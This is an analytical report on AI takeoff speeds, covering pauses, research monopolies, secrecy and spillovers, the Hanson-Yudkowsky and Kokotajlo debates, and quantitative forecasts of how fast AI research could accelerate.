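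These are voluntary, and the pressure to abandon them will be greatest when the race is closest. Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that the company proposing to slow down was winning. Amodei himself wants legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### Agreements between competitors

A laboratory that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, which is why OpenAI argues for shared rules. But American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement.

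According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposes that each laboratory individually adopt common limits. That may be easier to defend than a contract, but it may not be enough, because rivals can also break competition law through an unwritten understanding. A speed limit written into law would mostly avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than coordinating with its competitors. The legal risk therefore most weakens voluntary caps, which are the only ones that could start within weeks.

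### Whether a pause stores up growth

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop AI first. Another common objection is that a pause only postpones growth, because chip factories keep running during it and laboratories restart with far more computing power than before.

In the strong loop in the table above, the ten doublings take 14 months if computing grows 3.5-fold a year. Suppose laboratories stop all research for a year but keep buying chips at the same pace. Once they restart, the ten doublings take just over 7 months. The 12-month pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only 5 months and halves the time in which anyone could react to a takeoff already under way. If h is 0.2 from the restart onwards, the chance of the takeoff finishing without being stopped rises from 79% to 88%.

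This result depends on companies continuing to buy chips that they aren't allowed to use for research. Some would, since they would still need chips to serve customers with existing models. But if investors expected the pause to last, spending would probably fall. If the stock of chips also stopped growing, the takeoff would still take 14 months after the restart and would end a year later than without a pause.

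An extra year before takeoff could also be worth more than the months lost to a faster takeoff, if governments and safety researchers used the year well. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* doubts that waiting is the best way to do this work. It argues that automated research would speed up safety as well as capability, and that the case for using AI on alignment is at least as strong as the case for delaying so that people can do it themselves. This argument holds only if AI is as good at safety research as at capability research and people can check its work fast enough to rely on it.

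Catch-up growth also happens largely because a limit is lifted all at once. If a rule still held efficiency to one doubling every three months after the pause, ten doublings would take at least 30 months, however many chips the laboratories had stored. Altman and Brockman's thresholds could have a similar effect if they were close together and each took time to pass.

The effect of a pause also depends on what it covers. If it banned only large training runs, researchers could still find better methods in small experiments, then apply them all in the first large run afterwards. Algorithmic improvements would accumulate along with chips, so progress could jump further after such a ban than after a pause on all research.

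## What it takes to monopolise AI research

When OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models in September 2026, its competitors kept going and gained ground. A project with no serious competitors could pause without worrying about losing ground, or race ahead with nobody able to match it. One project could come to control a takeoff if its lead grew too large for rivals to close and it had the resources to keep it that way.

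### Research, markets and power

A research monopoly exists when one project does nearly all frontier AI research and its rivals cannot catch up. The monopoly threshold is the smallest lead, in months, that makes a monopoly affordable. It varies with how fast AI is improving, how much of the project's research leaks, who has the chips and how long the project can cover its costs. A government that can fund years of losses may need a smaller lead than a company that has to satisfy investors.

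Market share does not measure how far a company leads in AI research. A company could sell most of the world's AI services while three rivals were only weeks behind it in research. Another could have no rival at the frontier even though it sold nothing and used its models only for its own research.

A research monopoly also falls short of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one when its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the same definition. A project with a research monopoly might come to dominate the world, but it would still need machines, energy and some way of resisting governments. Conversely, a state with an overwhelming army could dominate the world while buying its AI from somebody else.

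### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

The value of a head start depends on the growth curve. The table uses the three trajectories from Jones's equation in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. It assumes that two projects follow the same curve with the same number of chips and learn nothing from each other, but one starts later. It shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is than the follower's when the leader completes its tenth doubling.

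| Rival's lag | Accelerating (p = 1.3) | Exponential (p = 1) | Slowing (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 3 months | 6.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 21 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 102 | 4 | 1.5 |

In all three columns, a leader with a six-month start is twice as far along as its rival after the leader's first doubling. If growth is exponential, the ratio stays at 2. If growth accelerates, the same six-month lead produces a ratio of 21 by the tenth doubling, and if growth slows, the ratio falls almost to 1.

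When p is above 1, the ratio is

(1 + L/R)^(1/(p − 1))

where L is the rival's lag and R is the time the leader has left before the equation reaches its asymptote. At the tenth doubling R is about four months, so even a lag of one month puts the rival behind by a factor of two.

The rival is still only six months behind, though, so a steep takeoff gives the leader a large but brief advantage, which is not yet a monopoly. If both projects hit a ceiling after ten doublings, the 21-fold lead disappears six months after the leader reaches it, unless the leader has used that time to stop the rival or to acquire something the rival can't copy.

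The rival can also catch up by using more chips. If λ is 0.8 and growth is accelerating, a rival that starts six months late draws level at the tenth doubling with 35% more chips than the leader. It needs 14% more if growth is exponential and 7% more if growth is slowing. A rival that waits to add chips needs far more of them. On the accelerating curve, it needs about 2.1 times as many as the leader if it gets the extra chips when the leader completes its fifth doubling, and 3.5 times as many if it gets them at the seventh. These figures leave out experiments and training time, but they show why a threshold in months means little unless we also know how many chips each side has.

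### The cost of giving up spillovers

A project that wants a monopoly has to stop its discoveries from helping others, and it may lose their help as a result. Burtsev studies this by extending his reproduction number to several laboratories, using the same kind of table that describes feedback between fields of research. Each entry measures how strongly one laboratory's improvements raise another's later productivity. If the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1, improvements amplify across the whole field, even if they would not amplify within any single laboratory working alone.

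Suppose two laboratories each score 0.7 on their own, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's work. The largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so together they accelerate. If one stops publishing but keeps reading the other's papers, the eigenvalue drops to 0.7, because improvements now flow in only one direction. The secretive laboratory gains on its rival, but neither laboratory accelerates any longer.

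Burtsev simulates three larger networks. The table gives the time from 2026 until any member of the network first reaches each level.

| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

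In the closed network, the leading laboratory starts exactly at the threshold for amplifying its own improvements, and the gaps between laboratories gradually widen. Every member of the open network is below that threshold, yet the network moves from AGI to ASI in less than half the time. In the third case, rival blocs work harder but learn from each other slowly and unevenly. They reach AGI first, then lose their advantage over the open network.

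Burtsev invented all these values and changed several at once, so the difference between 6.1 and 2.8 years doesn't measure how much secrecy delays ASI. The direction of the difference is more informative, because the open network reaches ASI sooner despite having less effort, a longer delay and weaker feedback inside its best laboratory than the closed one. In this model, sharing more than makes up for all three disadvantages.

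So secrecy can widen a project's lead and slow the whole field, including the project itself. A laboratory responsible for nine-tenths of all discoveries has much less to learn from others than one responsible for a tenth, so it loses less when the field slows. The later stages of gaining a monopoly are therefore easier than the early ones, because secrecy holds a project back less as its share of the research grows.

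### Secrecy, sales and rivals

Keeping a discovery secret is hard even when a laboratory publishes no method. Forethought gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that got better answers by reasoning for longer. The announcement included a graph of performance against computing power, and the graph alone made it much easier to reproduce similar systems. Buyers can also take robots and chips apart to see how they work, and employees can take what they know to a competitor.

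Selling access to a model gives away still more, because a customer can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. But a laboratory that doesn't sell its best model gives up revenue it could spend on chips. If that left it with half the chips it could otherwise afford, its research would slow by 43%, again with λ at 0.8. It would also lose the feedback that outside users of the model would provide. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes training directly on user feedback as the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate.

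Another way to hold a lead is to outspend everyone. A leading company might attract most of the available investment with better demonstrations, or pay more for chips because its algorithms get more out of them. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a 2021 attempt to model the takeoff debate, adds that high fixed costs keep competitors out. But buying most of the world's AI chips would push up their price, and chip companies would have good reason to keep more than one customer.

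The leader could also try to stop its rivals by lobbying for favourable rules, taking them over or sabotaging them. Competition law restricts takeovers, and a state could retaliate if its project were sabotaged. Lobbying costs little compared with a frontier training run, so the leader may try it first, though a government willing to restrict rivals could restrict the leader as well.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a single winner

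*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the 2008 blog posts in which the two argued about whether a single project could do all this. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that would use its tools to improve its tools and keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

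The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who explained in 1962 how computer tools could help improve one another. In 1968 his team first showed the public the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. In Hanson's view, this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

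Hanson also listed what widens or narrows the gap between the best competitor and the rest. It widens when one win helps a firm to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when firms need one another's products, share standards or leak information. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked more easily. He accused futurists of "dreams of autarky", meaning they overestimate how self-sufficient future groups will be.

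Yudkowsky accepted the list but thought Hanson had left out the most important item, how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its own work. He also expected improvements to stay where they were made. AI programs in 2008 had incompatible designs, and someone writing a new one might reuse data but never another program's learned knowledge. Even two copies of the same program would store what they learned about an apple in different internal languages. He thought AIs would have to be capable of AI theory to understand and trade improvements, and that a takeoff would already have begun by then.

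The premise about incompatible designs has held up poorly. Most laboratories now build on the transformer, and anyone can download a trained model and develop it further. Yudkowsky had said that programmers didn't import ready-made knowledge of this kind. His view on generality has held up better, because he doubted that an economy of specialised AIs, each able to do one human job, would come before AI that could learn many jobs, and the leading systems today are general.

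Hanson's comparison with Engelbart also has a weakness, which is that Engelbart's tools helped people work but could not improve themselves, so their failure is little evidence about AI that can. The record so far supports Hanson's view that improvements do not stay local, but almost all of it comes from years when people did the research.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Hanson's side of the debate suggests that a gradual takeoff would prevent any one project from dominating. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might still dominate. His "soft takeoff" resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough to overpower everyone else since that revolution began, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at the faster pace.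 Technology companies often have leads of that length today, and one might keep its lead for a few years by hoarding ideas.

In January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the argument because its last step had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. If a project has 90 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals gain 30 new ideas a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone's progress then speeds up tenfold, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months ahead.

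He compares two projects that hoard all their discoveries to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows but the time between them stays at three seconds. In practice, a project gets many of its ideas from outside. If 90% of its progress comes from public discoveries, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks dramatically.

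Suppose rivals have all public knowledge but nothing more, and public knowledge doubles every D months. If they lack a share s of what the leader knows, they are D × log₂(1/(1 − s)) months behind.

| Share of the leader's knowledge that rivals lack | Lead if public knowledge doubles every 24 months | Lead if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 months | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 24 months | 3 months |
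| 90% | 80 months | 10 months |

The leader would have to raise the secret share from 50% to 99.6% to keep a 24-month lead as the doubling time fell from 24 months to 3. Kokotajlo thinks holding a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo still believes the other steps. He also thinks that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably have enough to dominate. He reached that figure by judgement rather than calculation. When a reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas after all, he answered "Maybe". If so, the shrinking of time leads would matter less.

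The retraction also has little bearing on research monopolies. A project that does nearly all frontier research produces most of the progress itself, so its lead in time doesn't shrink as progress speeds up. The review does show that an ordinary technological lead won't turn into a monopoly just because everything gets faster.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought asks a related question about countries. In its analysis, which is by Tom Davidson, AI and robots let an economy turn output into more workers, so bigger economies grow faster. Output follows

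Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, the smaller one has only tripled by the date when the larger one's output goes to infinity.

But countries can trade, and those left out could form their own bloc, so one country could outgrow the rest only if it started with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, though together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

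Trade is also hard to give up. No country makes every part of a modern chip, and in one of Davidson's examples, suddenly ending trade cuts everyone's output to a third. He thinks a leading country might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster, since it would soon recover.

Davidson takes the copying of technology more seriously. AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories, for example, because thinking is worth most when combined with machines and workers, and most of those are outside the United States. The new robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks this would most likely happen through an alliance trying to exclude authoritarian states.

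Kokotajlo disputed this in the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed, so they would hardly matter to a country progressing 100 times as fast as normal. He added that once AI had replaced the researchers, rivals would have few people left to bribe or recruit. Davidson replied that followers would have AI to help them copy. They agreed that a follower six months behind would copy faster than people could, but more slowly than the leader would invent. Davidson estimated that in a steep software takeoff, a six-month lead might mean a millionfold difference in effective computing.

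Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what happens when software stops improving. Davidson expects followers to get nearly equal AI soon afterwards and to have years to catch up, if factories take that long to multiply. Kokotajlo expects the leader's industry to be growing too fast by then for them to catch up. But he abandoned one of his examples, in which Israel led by six months with 5% of the world's computing power, because the United States had more than ten times as much and would catch up quickly.

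A company would find it easier than a country to coordinate its sales, but it would start with much less capital. Davidson supposes that a company gains a monopoly on frontier AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's, which is about $400 trillion. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, the company would finish with about $1.7 trillion. He has since said that faster doubling is more plausible if a software explosion comes first. Even so, a research monopoly of less than a year looks too short for a company to dominate the physical economy, unless the AI finds a much faster way to build.

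In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues conclude that a takeoff driven by software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company. They think a takeoff that needs better chips would also give power to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and that one that needs new factories would spread power most widely, with China and the Gulf states likely to play a large part.

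### Leads at the end of 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a public measure of how far followers lag behind the leaders. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average, and 8 points lower on its capabilities index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind on 3 December.

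Estimates of how far open models trail the leading closed ones vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to ability, because developers can't see the questions in advance. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical gap at 6 to 18 months and calls its stability remarkable, given that open laboratories have far smaller budgets. Outspending the open laboratories has kept the leaders ahead but has not stopped the open laboratories from keeping pace behind them.

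By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a gap of 8 index points corresponds to about 3.4 times the software efficiency and roughly twice the research productivity. These figures overstate the disadvantage of a follower who can pay to use the leader's public model, because the gap that matters for research is between the leader's best internal model and the best model a rival can build or rent.

Outsiders can rarely measure that gap, but there are signs of it. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December, reports that each company separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. Their internal models are evidently ahead of anything on sale. But two competitors made these findings independently at about the same time, which would be unlikely if either had a research monopoly.

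Distillation helps followers keep up only with released models. If laboratories hold their best models back for longer, the gap between those models and open-weight ones could widen even if the followers' own abilities don't change. Followers also need chips, which distillation doesn't provide.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres to have licences for advanced AI chips if they supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. One of them, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these rented chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese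 AI model development*. In Jones's equation with λ at 0.8, a laboratory's pace would halve if it lost 58% of its chips.

If the rule works as intended, it will remove some of the closest followers from the race. Because this would help every leading American laboratory at once, it could widen the national lead considerably without bringing any one company much closer to a monopoly.

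## How the parameters combine into a gradual or steep trajectory

The returns to research, r, determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Whether a takeoff is gradual or steep also depends on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research, how short a research cycle can get and how much room for improvement is left.

The table extends the ten-doublings example from Jones's equation. λ is 0.8 throughout, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months unless an initial speed-up shortens it.

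| Case | Time taken | Total gain | Shortest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.6 | 28 months | 1,024-fold | 4 weeks |
| r = 1.6, each doubling needs a cycle of at least 3 months | 36 months | 1,024-fold | 3 months |
| r = 1.6, headroom of five doublings | 21 months | 32-fold | 11 weeks |
| r = 0.8 | 121 months | 1,024-fold | 6 months |
| r = 0.8, tenfold initial speed-up | 12 months | 1,024-fold | 18 days |
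| r = 1.6, tenfold initial speed-up | 2.8 months | 1,024-fold | 3 days |
| r = 0.8 or 1.6, tenfold initial speed-up, 3-month cycles | 30 months | 1,024-fold | 3 months |

The initial speed-up is a one-off gain, measured as how many times faster progress becomes when AI takes over AI research, before any feedback. It divides every doubling time by the same number, so a tenfold speed-up turns the 121-month passage into a 12-month one. Anyone living through that year would call it a steep takeoff, even though the feedback loop was fading and each doubling took 15% longer than the one before.

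Cycle time matters most when everything else is fast. A three-month minimum cycle time adds only 8 months to the 28-month passage, but it makes the 2.8-month passage more than ten times as long. After a tenfold speed-up, ten doublings take 30 months whether r is 0.8 or 1.6. This assumes that each cycle brings only one doubling, which is harsh, since one new model could bring several. If each cycle could bring five, the minimum for ten doublings would be six months, and it would slow only the takeoff with r at 1.6.

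Headroom determines where takeoff ends. With five doublings left, software stops improving at 32 times its starting efficiency, which may or may not be enough to take AI far beyond human abilities. The 21 months also depend on returns holding up all the way to that ceiling. If returns fall earlier, progress slows sooner.

All these times are for software. Suppose the 12-month passage ends with AI that can run industry without people, and the stock of machines then takes a year to double. A year after the laboratory finished its thousandfold improvement, the world would have only twice as many machines. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI can do all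 their intellectual work. Two people could agree on every row of the table and still give very different estimates of that number.

A shorter passage is also less likely to be interrupted. If stops occur at a rate of 20% per year, the 121-month passage has a 13% chance of finishing, while the 12-month passage has an 82% chance.

The initial speed-up also affects how much advantage a lead gives. If r is 0.8 and a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader's software is only 1.2 times as efficient as the rival's when the leader completes its tenth doubling. If both projects get a tenfold speed-up, the same six-month lead makes the leader's software about ten times as efficient. The leader benefits only if it can protect its work from theft. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can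 secure their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

### The size of the initial speed-up

The speed-up from "full automation" depends on the definition, which could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones. Forethought supposes that 30 equally capable AIs replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900, while the computing available for experiments stays the same.

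| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the overall effect | 10-fold |
| Asking them about each source of gain separately | 28-fold |
| Asking researchers how much a cut in computing would slow them down | 21-fold |
| A simple economic model of research | 15-fold |

The five researchers' answers were 5-fold and 14-fold for AI progress as a whole. Forethought doubles these figures because it attributes half of recent progress to software and assumes that the other half, which comes from growth in computing, stops.

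The economic model gives labour and experiments equal weight. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate some of one another's work, while having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. Together, the two changes speed it up 15-fold. But the simulation that uses these estimates has an equation that doesn't distinguish more researchers from faster ones, and there 900 times as much labour speeds up progress 7.7-fold rather than 15-fold.

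Forethought settles on a speed-up of 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8. It chose these cautious figures partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy discoveries. The estimate depends at least as much on which level of AI is being considered as on the method. Research for *AI 2027*, a scenario of a fast takeoff, put the speed-up at 5-fold for AI that matches the best human coders and 417-fold for a superhuman AI researcher.

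Some of the speed-up may have already happened. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If computing still accounts for half of normal progress and grows at its old rate, AI must be making software improve about 2.4 times as fast. Forethought measures the speed-up relative to the pace of 2020 to 2024, so an eventual eightfold speed-up would leave only a further factor of 3.3. The "one-off" factor therefore arrives gradually, and there may be no visible jump in progress when AI replaces the last human researcher.

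### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a simulation for Forethought that starts when AI takes over the research and holds computing fixed. Software doubles every three months before the takeover. A doubling here means any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers, which is why it comes faster than a doubling of training efficiency. After the takeover, each doubling takes

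2^(q × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Doubling research labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^q, where q is λ times the weight of labour relative to experiments. As in Forethought's headroom estimate, r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with random values from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
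| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, with computing fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| q | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median r began as Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. Adjustments much like those in Forethought's earlier report on automating AI research raised it to 4 and then lowered it to 1.7, and an allowance for returns falling by 2030 lowered it to 1.2. Each of the five steps changed r by more than the factor of 1.2 that separates the final median from 1.

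The next table gives the results. As a simple check, the last column shows the results with the same initial speed-up and ceiling but no feedback, so that progress continues at a constant pace until it reaches the ceiling.

| AI progress at the recent pace | Time it fits into | Simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 10% |
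| 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Fitting three years of AI progress into one takes a sixfold speed-up in software, and 60% of the randomly sampled values for the initial speed-up are at least that high. Adding feedback hardly changes the probability, because it speeds up progress when r is above 1 and slows it when r is below 1. So Forethought's main result, that a software takeoff would probably fit three years of progress into one, depends mostly on guesses about the initial speed-up. Feedback matters much more for the extreme cases. It roughly doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months, and ten years in four months would be impossible without it.

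The same is true with the median inputs. An eightfold speed-up alone would produce three years of progress in nine months, and feedback shortens that to about seven. At the start, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the one before. If r is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes 37% longer than the one before, and the eightfold speed-up is gone after about seven doublings, which amount to less than a year's worth of ordinary AI progress.

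Distance to the ceiling has little effect on the three-year result, since even the lowest value leaves room for six years of progress. It matters a lot for fitting ten years of progress into one, which also requires returns to stay high for most of the way. The fourth input, q, changes how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

Three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. Six years of progress would be a millionfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms. Using an estimate by AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Forethought calculates that this increase could turn 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million far more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

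Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which laboratories have to retrain their models and use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. The chance of three years of progress in one stayed at 57%, and the chance of ten years was 19%. Shortening the runs reduces the acceleration somewhat, but the laboratory can lengthen them again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler too. However, this version lets training time shrink without limit, so it doesn't test the effect of a fixed three-month cycle. The table of ten doublings suggests that effect could be large.

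In another version, AI's help grows over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because Forethought also gave this version a higher r and a more distant ceiling to match its earlier starting point.

Forethought advises trusting these results to at most one significant figure. The simulation leaves out growth in computing, which would make takeoff faster. It also leaves out forces that could halt progress, even brief pauses for people to check that a new model is safe.

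### Davidson's 2023 model

In a 2023 takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson treated the move from 20% to 100% automation of intellectual tasks as a distance covered at a certain speed. The distance was the increase in effective compute needed to train AI that could do all of these tasks instead of 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was a 10,000-fold increase, with anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

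His estimate of the duration went through several steps:

- If effective compute for the largest training run grew about threefold a year, with no help from AI, takeoff would take 8 years.
- A more careful model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthened this to 12 years.
- Letting AI automate part of the research and the economy shortened it to 5 years.
- Random variation of the inputs gave a median of about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 10 months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

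Davidson also thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year. He reasoned that AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, at a time when software was already doubling about once a year. This forecast, too, relied mainly on the initial speed-up.

The 2023 model included hardware research, spending on chips and partial automation. Davidson and Houlden later dropped all three to study software more closely. They added a ceiling and set r from evidence about AI research. Because their model starts at full automation, its results describe what happens after the three years in the earlier model.

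The largest change since then is in how forecasters choose the distance. Davidson relied on comparisons with the human brain and on guesses about how much training human-level AI would need. Newer models use measurements of what AI can already do. These measurements are narrower, but they can show within months that a forecast is wrong.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published one of these newer models in December 2025 and has revised it several times. The AI Futures Model divides AI research into coding and *research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Automating coding alone soon leaves research short of computing power for experiments. A fast takeoff usually requires AI's research taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find, so that it learns more from each experiment than from the last.

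In the first version, this usually didn't happen. If only taste improved, 38% of simulations accelerated, and each doubling of AI's effect on research took 20% longer than the one before in the median simulation. But computing power also grows in this model, so takeoff could still be fairly quick. With Eli Lifland's inputs, AI had a 26% chance of going from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance of doing so within three years.

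The 2026 revisions mostly moved the dates earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model predicted the date from METR's time horizon, although nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives to the time horizon, AI companies' revenue and how much faster AI makes their engineers.

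Then METR's study of Anthropic contradicted the model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the fastest progress, the August version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues responded with several new estimates for when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which they define as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

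| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of which research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

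All the forecasters now think such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028 at 35% to 65%, so they think it quite possible that the step from one to the other will take less than a year.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all depend heavily on data from one company over a few months. The February date also comes from a small minority of simulations, whose unusual inputs happened to match METR's figure. Because the model assigned a probability of less than 4% to what then happened, its equations may be wrong as well as its inputs, and discarding the other simulations can't fix the equations. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

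A simpler model also depends on recent data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cut the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. In February, it predicted that AI would do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, assuming that computing and algorithms kept improving at their current rates. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency grew between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035. Existing trends might therefore be enough for a large takeoff a few years later, even without superhuman research taste.

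Tadepalli (2026) objects to the newest forecast in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He argues that METR's evidence is about AI research, so it can't show how soon an AI that excels there will master other fields, where it may need data that only the outside world can provide. He also thinks Anthropic has probably given its more productive researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. In one model he cites, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That would still leave a factor of about 1.6 to explain, not far below 1.7. For the extra computing power to matter as much as AI, as he expects, it would have to make progress closer to 1.4 times as fast.

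His most persuasive objection is to the speed-ups that staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing to use OpenAI's newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. Because the question compared the newest models with a fairly recent one rather than with no AI, 1.3 probably understates AI's total effect. It still casts doubt on a speed-up of seven, and even more on the twelve that Anthropic's staff reported.

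In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, which comes mostly from one laboratory, where even the size of the current speed-up is disputed.

### What each side assumes

Most of the older disagreements about takeoff can be restated as disagreements about these parameters. Martin and Eth did much of this work in 2021 with a table in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which sets out how they understood the public views of three well-known participants and a typical sceptic. Here it is in slightly simpler words:

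| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does self-improvement cause an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a jump around human level for other reasons? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How does the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles every few years or more slowly |
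| Do many projects have comparable AI? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

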